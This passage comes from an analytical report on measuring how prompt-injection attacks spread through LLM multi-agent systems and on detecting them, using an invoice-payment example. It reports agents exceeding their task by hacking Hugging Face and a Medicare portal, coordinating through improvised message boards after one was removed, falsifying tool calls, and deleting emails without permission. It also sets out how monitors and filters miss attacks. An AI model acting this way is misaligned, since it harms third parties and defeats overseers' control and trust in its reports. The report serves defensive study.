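All of this assumes a branching process in which every compromised agent contacts the same number of agents, none of them already compromised. Each contact has the same chance of success, independent of the others. Each agent spreads the attack for only one round, and the attack works as well on the tenth agent in a chain as on the first.

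Assuming that every contact is with an uncompromised agent is reasonable early in an outbreak in a large network, but useless for a system of four agents. In a network of 1,000 agents with random contacts and an R of 1.2, an outbreak that takes off reaches only about 31% of them, because more and more contacts are with already compromised agents. R also doesn't measure how fast an attack spreads. An attack with an R of 1.2 is an emergency if a round takes ten minutes, but leaves time to respond if a round takes a month.

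*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adapts epidemic models to LLM agents, counting infected sessions instead of infected agents. The same model can behave normally in one session and unsafely in another, and a reset can make a session vulnerable again. Counting by session suits the invoice system, where a compromise ends once the invoice is processed unless part of it enters long-term memory.

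For systems that mix model families, the paper uses a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the average number of agents in one family that a compromised agent in another family (or the same one) compromises, and R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Suppose half the agents run on a weak model, which attacks compromise 30% of the time, and half on a strong one, at 5%. If every agent contacts two of each kind, R is

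2 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.7

If agents contact only their own kind, the average chance of success is unchanged, but R among the weak agents is 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, so the attack can grow among them. This could easily happen where each department chooses its own model and its agents mostly contact each other.

### Correlated failure

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If two agents each miss an attack with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both miss it is

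p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If each agent has a p = 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% when their failures are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together. So a second check can reduce the risk by 90%, by 45%, or not at all, depending on the correlation.

Reid and colleagues use "monoculture collapse" for the extreme case, in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* assumes independent failures only as a baseline, since shared prompts and model versions and correlated loads can make failures cluster.

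Clustering can make the reproduction number badly misleading. Suppose the average success rate is 20% because one attack in five works on every agent and the rest work on none. With four contacts, the average R is still 0.8, but the attacks that work have an R of 4. The company would see one attack in five compromise the network and the rest do nothing, rather than many outbreaks of about five agents.

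The operator can estimate the correlation by running the same attacks on the document reader and the policy checker and comparing which ones succeed on each. Moving one agent to another provider's model may lower the correlation but doesn't guarantee independence, since many of the attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition also worked on other models.

### Experiments with self-spreading prompts

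An early study, *Prompt Infection* (2024), placed one compromised agent in a simulated society of agents. The number of compromised agents soon fell to zero unless the planted text also raised its own importance score in the agents' memory.

Two years later, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that people actually use for personal agents. The 2,250 trials, run on an isolated network, combined five models, three routes of infection and three harmful actions, and 63% succeeded. Attacks spread through chains of up to five transmissions. They weakened along the way mainly because the models reworded the text as they passed it on, which violates the assumption that an attack stays equally effective. If every compromised agent contacted five others, a 63% success rate would imply an R of about 3.2, but an experiment on an isolated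 network can't measure how many others a deployed agent contacts.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives better evidence on spread itself. Its agents are personal assistants with private memories and no direct connection to each other. Their users exchange reports, code and notes, and each assistant reads and writes files for its own user. The attacker plants text in one file. To spread, the attack must enter an assistant's memory, reappear in a later file, and enter the memory of the next assistant that reads it. The main tests used 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each, and ran each twice per model.

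| Model | Assistants with the attacker's goal in memory | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Estimated chance of continuing after each hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for simulations that ended while the attack was still spreading, as 65 of 69 did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It estimates the chance of continuing by dividing the number of continuations by the number of continuations plus the number of chains that stopped by themselves. Suppose ten chains each reach hop 3, which makes 20 continuations after hop 1. If all ten then stop by themselves, the estimate is 20/30, or 67%. If the simulation cuts off eight of them and only two stop by themselves, it is 20/22, or 91%. An operator who ends a test early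 and counts the cut-off chains as stops will underestimate how far an attack can spread.

Between 69% and 100% of clean assistants that read a contaminated file adopted the attacker's goal, depending on the model. Only 18% to 55% of the files they read were contaminated, which limited the spread.

The researchers also ran each model in three larger networks of 30 assistants, starting with three contaminated files. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants compromised early went on to compromise 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, later fell below 1 as fewer clean assistants remained.

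An operator must estimate R from the first few rounds of an attack, because the average over a finished outbreak in a closed network is always below 1, however fast the attack spread at first. For example, an attack that starts with three assistants and reaches all 30 has made 27 transmissions, an average of 0.9 per compromised assistant. The first few rounds contain little data, however. With four contacts per agent, R is below 1 if each contact has less than a 25% chance of passing on the attack. If the true chance is 20%, it takes about 560 independent contacts, from 140 compromised agents, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that R is below 1.

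The spread was also very uneven. Of the compromised assistants, 53% compromised no others, while the 20% that spread the attack most caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single file led directly or indirectly to 22 of 30 infections and was still infecting assistants that read it 41 time steps after its creation. Resetting an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the file could compromise the assistant again. The most widely read files are therefore the obvious ones for a company to screen first.

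The study favoured the attacker in several ways. The researchers optimised the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They abandoned a similar search for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. All assistants in a network ran on the same model. In the main experiments, a service run by the attacker also restored the planted text whenever an assistant wrote a new file, so rewording could not weaken it. The results show what a well-prepared attacker might achieve in a uniform network, and the reproduction numbers come from only twelve runs.

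There is less evidence from real networks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that contained instructions planted for AI readers over a 72-hour period. This count covers attempts and doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

### Communication structure and faulty agents

How far an error travels depends partly on which agents send messages to which. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) distinguished three structures. In a linear system, messages go one way down a chain. In a flat system, agents exchange messages with each other. In a hierarchical system, agents form a tree with a single agent at the top.

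The newer *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced faults into the messages and left the agents intact. It compared the structures using the same tasks, models and faults. When a message failed to arrive, switching from a sequential to a flat structure rescued 584 of roughly 880 runs and caused no new failures. The flat structure helped when its extra connection already carried the information that later agents needed.

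In another matched comparison, the failures divided as follows:

| Structure | Runs that failed | Silent failures, share of all runs | Silent failures, share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 94.6% | 17.6% | 18.6% |
| Hierarchical | 94.7% | About 17% | 18.1% |
| Flat | 32.1% | 16.6% | 51.6% |

The flat structure prevented most failures, but hardly any of the silent ones, which are the most dangerous for a company that pays bills automatically. Operators who compared only the overall loss of task success would overestimate the benefit, so they should report silent failures separately.

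The invoice system is sequential. If the policy checker could read the PDF directly, it could recover a field that the document reader had dropped, or notice that the reader had changed an account number. But it would also be exposed to the planted line, and outside text would be one step from the payments agent instead of two. A connection that makes a system more reliable can therefore also make it easier to attack, so the operator needs to test both effects before adding it.

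*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones. A faulty document reader might misread one digit of an account number, and the bank will probably reject the transfer, but a compromised reader supplies the attacker's valid account number. Tests with random errors can therefore seriously underestimate the loss from an attack.

### Two weeks of *Agents of Chaos*

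Most of these experiments used simulations or scripted tasks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead let twenty AI researchers interact freely with a small group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks and try to make them misbehave. The setup included six named agents on two chat servers, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines.

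In the case closest to a self-spreading attack, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a shared rulebook, and later added harmful rules to it. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also gave another agent the link to the rulebook without being told to, which shows how an attack can travel through an ordinary helpful exchange. The account describes the second agent receiving the rulebook but not obeying it, so only Ash counts as compromised under the strictest definition.

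Other attempts failed. When a researcher tried to use an agent to broadcast hidden instructions to others, the agent decoded the message, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused to post it. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. A model in which agents can only infect each other leaves out the warnings they can send through the same channel.

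Shapira and colleagues presented their cases as evidence that such failures exist. They say explicitly that they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and they did not document every failed attempt. The study is useful for choosing which connections to test, but it doesn't provide the data needed to calculate a reproduction number.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The largest documented case of agents spreading harmful behaviour among themselves involved no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability and had intended each agent to work alone. The agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They used these messages to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models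 and datasets. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the attack was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their test tasks.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the behaviour spread. The first message on the board dates from 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced it, hundreds switched to the attack, and about 700 eventually took part.

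The share of agents reached depends on the denominator:

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | A few percent at most |
| Agents on the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

An agent already on the board was almost certain to join the attack. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR attributes their participation to a general inclination to help their peers and an expectation that the results would be useful.

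These figures don't give a reproduction number, because many agents had the same reason to attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the activity came from a single internal research model, which had learned during training to use improvised channels. Agents running the same model on the same unsolved tasks may act alike without influencing each other. Separating influence from these shared causes would require rerunning the agents without access to the board and counting how many still attacked.

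Contact did matter, however. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task to get information for the others. Scoring each agent separately would count this as a failed task, even though the agent had helped the group's attack.

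Removing one channel did not stop the agents from communicating. They had left each other notes in the same service since May. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board then in use, but those on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, restricted what agents could do with it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July.

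Both reports have limits as evidence. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. The reports also appear to disagree about how reliable the records are. METR found that agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Investigators need accurate records to measure spread because they use them to reconstruct which agents influenced which others.

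The incident is evidence that behaviour can spread through shared messages, but the 58% and the 90% are not success rates for prompt injection, because nobody had planted an instruction. They also don't apply directly to deployed products. In OpenAI's own preliminary tests, agents compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often with the prompts and harness of its commercial products. The finding that applies most directly to the invoice system is that agents can use any shared place they can write to as a channel. The operator's diagram for counting the steps to the payments agent should therefore include the ledger's comment field, the notes in the order database and the shared memory.

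## Detecting attacks in live traffic

Staged attacks measure the invoice system's vulnerability, which is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. The operator also needs to know the system's exposure, which is how often someone attempts an attack, and can learn this only from live traffic. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. A system that fails against 2% of attacks but accepts bills only from 20 known suppliers might go a year without an attack, while one that fails against only 0.1% can expect ten fraudulent payments if it receives 10,000 altered invoices.

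### Why the number of blocked attacks is ambiguous

Suppose a filter reads every incoming message and blocks those that look like attacks. If N messages arrive and A of them are attacks, the filter blocks on average

s·A + f·(N − A)

messages. Here s is its sensitivity, the share of attacks it catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless messages it blocks. In this invented example, the number of blocked messages rises from 160 to 220 for three different reasons:

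| | Messages | Attacks | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Blocked | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 100 | 60% | 0.10% | 160 | 40 |
| More attacks | 100,000 | 200 | 60% | 0.10% | 220 | 80 |
| More sensitive filter | 100,000 | 100 | 90% | 0.13% | 220 | 10 |
| More harmless traffic | 160,000 | 100 | 60% | 0.10% | 220 | 40 |

The number of blocked messages can rise because attackers try more often, the filter becomes more sensitive, or harmless traffic grows. If attackers double their efforts, twice as many attacks get through. The more sensitive filter cuts that number by three quarters, and extra harmless traffic leaves it unchanged. Dividing blocked messages by all messages helps to identify traffic growth, because the share falls from 0.16% to 0.14% in that case. To check whether the filter has changed, the operator can run stored messages from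 the earlier period through the current version. If it also blocks 220 of those, attackers did not cause the rise. A falling count is just as ambiguous, since attackers may have found wording that the filter doesn't recognise.

### The base rate

Most messages are harmless, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one million messages contain 100 attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. It raises

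0.95 × 100 + 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 95 + 5,000 = 5,095

alerts, of which only 1.9% are real. If π is the base rate, the share of messages that are attacks, then the share of alerts that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

At 10,000 messages a day, the million messages take 100 days to arrive. Clerks would have to check about 51 alerts a day to find about one attack, which would take a little over four hours at five minutes per alert. That may be worthwhile if an attack can cost €40,000. But automatically rejecting every flagged invoice would block about 50 legitimate ones a day.

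For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless message in 10,500. The operator could be 95% confident that the rate was this low only after the detector had processed about 32,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

Screening the traffic between agents as well produces more false alarms, just as adding drift charts does. If the detector checks all seven model calls for each invoice and its errors are independent, it flags about 3.4% of harmless invoices, or roughly 345 a day. The extra checks catch more attacks only if some detect attacks that others miss.

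The other way to get more useful alerts is to look where attacks are more common. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. These violations are not attacks, but monitoring traffic where attacks are twice as common would raise the share of real alerts in the example from 1.9% to 3.7%.

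In the invoice system, a changed bank account is a much better indicator. Suppose 2,000 of the million messages name an account that differs from the one on file, and all 100 attacks are among them. Applied only to these messages, the detector would raise 95 real alerts and about ten false ones. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in this group, though, because honest letters about a new account resemble attacks. If it were 10%, about a third of the alerts would be real, which is still far better than 1.9%. This approach misses attacks with other goals, such as leaking a contract.

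### Planting known attacks

The detector in the example missed five attacks. To have a 50% chance of finding at least one of them by reading messages at random, clerks would have to read about 129,000 of the messages that the detector let through, which would take more than 10,000 hours.

The operator can plant test attacks in the live traffic and count how many the company finds. The planted invoices should name an account the company owns, so that it loses no money if one is missed and paid. The harness also has to keep them out of the agents' long-term memory and the real ledger.

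Suppose the operator plants 200 altered invoices. The detector flags 150, and the clerks who review the alerts recognise 120 of these as attacks. The company therefore finds 60% of planted attacks. If clerks also confirm 60 real attacks in the same period, the estimated total is

60 / 0.60 = 100

so about 40 real attacks went unnoticed. Using the detector's own rate of 75% would give a total of only 80, because it leaves out the attacks that clerks dismissed. Clerks who see mostly false alarms may well dismiss real ones. With 200 planted attacks, the true share found could be anywhere from 53% to 67%, which puts the total between 90 and 113 even before allowing for chance in the 60.

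The estimate covers only attacks like the planted ones. Suppose three of the 60 confirmed attacks hid their instructions in photographs, and the company finds only 10% of such attacks. The total is then 57 / 0.60 + 3 / 0.10 = 125, not the 100 obtained by applying the 60% rate to all of them. If the company never finds a certain kind of attack, that kind adds nothing to the confirmed count, and no correction based on other attacks can reveal it. The company should report a separate rate for each kind of planted attack and add new kinds as testers invent them.

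### Predicting a violation with SafetyDrift

A detector that judges each step separately can also miss harm that builds up over several. For example, an agent might read customers' emails, save some of the text to a file, and send a summary that contains personal details. Each step looks normal, but together they leak data. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) is an attempt to predict such violations before they happen.

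Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The sequence of levels is modelled as a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next level depend only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, one that the agent can't leave, because nobody can unsend an email. The estimated probabilities for one step are:

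| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

An agent at the mild level can reach a violation within two steps by going there directly, by staying at mild first, or by passing through elevated. The probability is

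0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 24%

The probability of a violation within h steps is an entry of the matrix Pʰ, where P contains the one-step probabilities. For five steps, it is 46% starting from the mild level and 30% starting from the critical level. The mild level looks more dangerous because it occurs mostly in tasks that involve sending messages, where violations are common. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore estimate a separate matrix for each type of task, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted risk passes the threshold for that type.

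The dataset consists of 357 runs of a single agent, built on Claude Sonnet, on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. The monitor was trained on 285 runs and tested on the other 72, 38 of which contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| LLM judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| LLM judge, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
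| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

SafetyDrift gave an average of 3.7 steps of warning. Each check took less than 0.001 milliseconds, compared with about 600 milliseconds for the judges.

Task type alone predicted violations in this test about as well as SafetyDrift did. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of 157 runs in system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before it began would have caught 97% of all violations and raised false alarms in 12% of safe runs. The test therefore doesn't establish that monitoring the agent's steps adds much to knowing the task type.

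The labels also favor the monitor, because they define a violation by the same risk levels that the monitor uses. Neither depends on what an email says, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending a summary could still be counted as leaking data. By the same rules, every normal payment in the invoice system would be a violation, because it combines sensitive bank details, network access and a transfer that can't be undone. The operator would have to write rules that distinguish the supplier's account from an attacker's.

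False alarms are a further obstacle. More than half of the test runs contained violations, but if only 100 in a million runs did, the same monitor would raise about 118,000 false alarms while catching 95 violations. The test runs also contained no planted attacks, so the detection rate doesn't measure how well the monitor would catch an attacker who tries to keep the risk level low.

Dhodapkar and Pishori write that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. Their model implies this because it has no way back to a lower level and no state for a finished task. In their data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation.

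### The case for system-level threat monitoring

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper that argues for monitoring the whole application, including its tools, memory and retrieved documents. Its premise is that all complex software has defects. Language models also behave differently from run to run and are hard to verify formally, so testing and filters will always let some attacks through. The paper therefore recommends that operators treat attacks as a normal operating condition and prepare to respond to them. It bases this approach on endpoint detection and response, in which companies continuously monitor their computers and follow set procedures when something goes wrong.

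The paper lists 14 categories of threat, from prompt injection to model drift, and matches ways of attacking with records that could reveal them. Several would be useful in the invoice system:

| Attack | What to record | Use in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a tool's output | Unexpected fields, data types or lengths | Flag a due date that contains a sentence |
| Hidden characters | Difference between the raw and the cleaned text | Flag a PDF with invisible characters |
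| Tampering with memory | Who wrote each entry, and which answers used it | Trace a payment back to a false note about a supplier |
| Floods of tool calls | Number of tool calls per request | Flag an invoice that triggers 50 database searches |

The memory records would narrow down which notes to examine, though, like an ordinary trace, they can't show whether a note changed the decision. Checking fields would miss the most important attack, since the attacker's account number has the same format as the supplier's. A company that rents its model can't use some other proposals, such as tracking the model's internal representations.

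The argument that some attacks will get through is convincing. The paper's stronger claim, that monitoring is now a bigger barrier to trustworthy deployment than the models' abilities, needs evidence about how well monitoring works. The paper's accounts of prompt injection, memory tampering and denial of service use constructed examples and give no detection or false-alarm rates for the proposed signals. Even low false-alarm rates matter because false alarms accumulate across signals. If an operator used 30 independent signals, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, at least one would go off for 14% of harmless messages.

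### Detection delay and the Medicare portal

When monitoring misses a fault or attack, the detection delay (the time until the operator learns of it) can grow to weeks or months. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, with no outside attacker involved. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way to run commands on the portal's server.

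Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
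| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

OpenAI took at most 54 days to detect the break-in, and the agency took 84. The agency learned of it only because OpenAI sent an email, which went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the break-in.

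OpenAI had no live alarm for the break-in either. It found the break-in while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. Such a review requires old records, so a company that deletes its traces after 30 days could not have found a break-in from 54 days earlier.

An operator can also learn of an incident without knowing its extent. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The company's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), reported that the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online. An alert does not guarantee a response either, as the 27 June alert before the Hugging Face attack showed.

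### Delays in other incidents

OpenAI published reports on six more incidents with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered each one, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives the month in which two of them happened. Together with the cases above, they give these approximate delays:

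| Incident | Start | OpenAI learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 7 to 8 months |
| Agents share task files on public websites | April 2026 | 16 April 2026 | At most 15 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | At most 54 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |

The delay depends on which event counts as the start. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had already targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May. The delay would be about two months if measured from then.

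The delay can't be calculated for other incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers made the case public after finding about 17,000 posts, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident. Fortune (2026) notes that the company didn't say when it had learned of the posts.

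These cases are a selected sample, so their average is not a good estimate of the typical delay. They come from one developer's models, mostly during training and testing, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. It may therefore never publish a routine failure that staff caught within an hour.

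Published lists also omit incidents that nobody has discovered yet, which makes discovery delays look shorter than they are. This affects recent months most. An incident in August 2026 that takes eight months to discover can't appear in any list before April 2027.

An operator can better estimate the detection delay in its own system by recording when staff find each planted attack. Suppose they find 12 of 20 on the same day and five more within a week, but have not found the last three after 30 days. The median delay is less than a day. The average is unknown, and leaving out the three undetected attacks would make it look far too short.

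## How changes in the system alter its vulnerability

An attack success rate describes only the version of the invoice system that the operator tested. The rate may rise or fall later, mainly because a new model or prompt changes how the agents react to planted text, the harness loses a safety rule when it shortens a long history, or an entry in long-term memory alters later decisions. A change that makes the agents easier to attack can either harm or improve their task performance.

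### A new model or prompt

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for four models on the same tests. The rates below are for models with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards. All rates are per attempt except those in the last column.

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser | IPI, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 5.5% |
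| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 2.0% |

Opus 5 resists attacks better than Opus 4.8 in every column, though the coding column may overstate the gain because the attack tool had been optimized against earlier models. Switching from Sonnet 5 to the more capable Mythos 5 would make a company's agents harder to attack through a graphical interface, but attacks in a browser would succeed about 32 times as often. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against either model, so an operator who tested only the protected product would not see this difference until someone turned the safeguards off or an attacker got past them.

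Changing a model's settings can affect its vulnerability as much as changing the model. Turning on extended reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

Newer versions can also be less resistant to jailbreaks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the point release Fable 5.1. The success rate of attacks that need only a single persuasive message rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1. For one kind of harm, however, the success rate of a more elaborate automated search fell by more than half between the two versions. Fable 5's low overall rate came partly from refusing to engage at all, so a less evasive successor would have a higher rate even if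 it were no easier to break once it engaged.

These reversals are exceptions, at least for jailbreaks. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that newer models resist jailbreaks better on average, even on requests that are unlikely to have appeared in their training data. Attacks still succeeded up to 63% of the time against two recent models, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-3-235B.

A model's general ability predicts little about its vulnerability to planted instructions. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models on 40 tasks in a command-line environment, with and without attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Their correlation with scores on a standard knowledge test was only −0.28, which could easily be due to chance with 19 models. Dziemian and colleagues likewise concluded from their competition that a model's family and training matter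 more than its capability.

Prompt edits can have large effects too. On a set of attacks that Nguyen and colleagues chose for their high success, extra safety instructions in the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The accompanying drop in completed tasks varied by model, so an operator can't assume the same trade-off when copying the instructions to another system.

Published results are also a weak basis for choosing a model, so a company that pays invoices needs its own set of attacks for testing. On the IPI benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for its sibling Terra and 43.9% for Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, with success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The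 attacks and scenarios differ, so both rankings may be correct. A comparison by VentureBeat lists injection tests for four kinds of task in Anthropic's documents, one in OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 and none in Google's for Gemini 3.

### Rules lost when the harness shortens a history

When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the harness often replaces older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. The invoice system rarely needs it, because each invoice starts with a fresh context. But suppose the payments agent works through a long queue in one session, and a manager starts the session by writing "ask me before you pay a new account". If each invoice adds 500 tokens, the history reaches 100,000 tokens after 200 invoices. The harness then writes a summary that lists the remaining invoices and may omit the manager's rule.

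Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how compaction affects rule-following in seven models across nine tasks. Each session began with a rule, continued with harmless work and ended with a request that broke the rule. While the full history was in view, no model complied with the request. After one compaction, the models complied in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When no rule had been given, they complied in 47% of sessions.

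Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on external email, but by only 6 points for norms that models also learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Most of the invoice system's rules are of the more vulnerable type, because models don't learn company rules such as requiring a signature above €10,000 in training.

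The failure rate clearly depends on both the model that writes the summary and the agent that reads it, although Chen attributes the failures only to the former. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions after reading its own summary and in 53% after reading one by DeepSeek. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which agent read them. The exact rates are uncertain because each combination had only 15 sessions. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries should treat this as a change of model and retest.

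Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, began with an inbox. A user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, and deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 afterwards. These sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of "continue", so they are not 100 independent tests. The results divide as follows:

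| Rule in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Kept | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The 37% is close to Chen's 38% for summaries that had lost the rule. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced deletions, but they still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions, so an agent may break a rule it can still read.

Estimates of how often summaries drop rules vary widely, while the effects of losing them are more certain. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 example rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. For one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, the share ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Rules survived more often in shorter histories and when they were near the end. By contrast, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about 81% of 269 user constraints survived across 44 real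 coding sessions.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Many constraints in the coding sessions described the product, and an agent can recover those from the code it has already written. Only 6.2% of required features disappeared, compared with 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone. "Ask before paying a new account" belongs with the last two kinds. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 naturally occurring constraints from coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them, so the choice of summariser and prompt must matter too.

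Compaction can also harm ordinary work. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) uses only tasks that an agent had solved without compaction. After compaction, agents solved 56.7% of them on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser. Some of this loss may be normal variation between runs. Fixed test sets of single invoices would miss the problem because they never fill the context window. The closure measure of Hafez and colleagues could also miss it, because compaction counts as a declared transformation.

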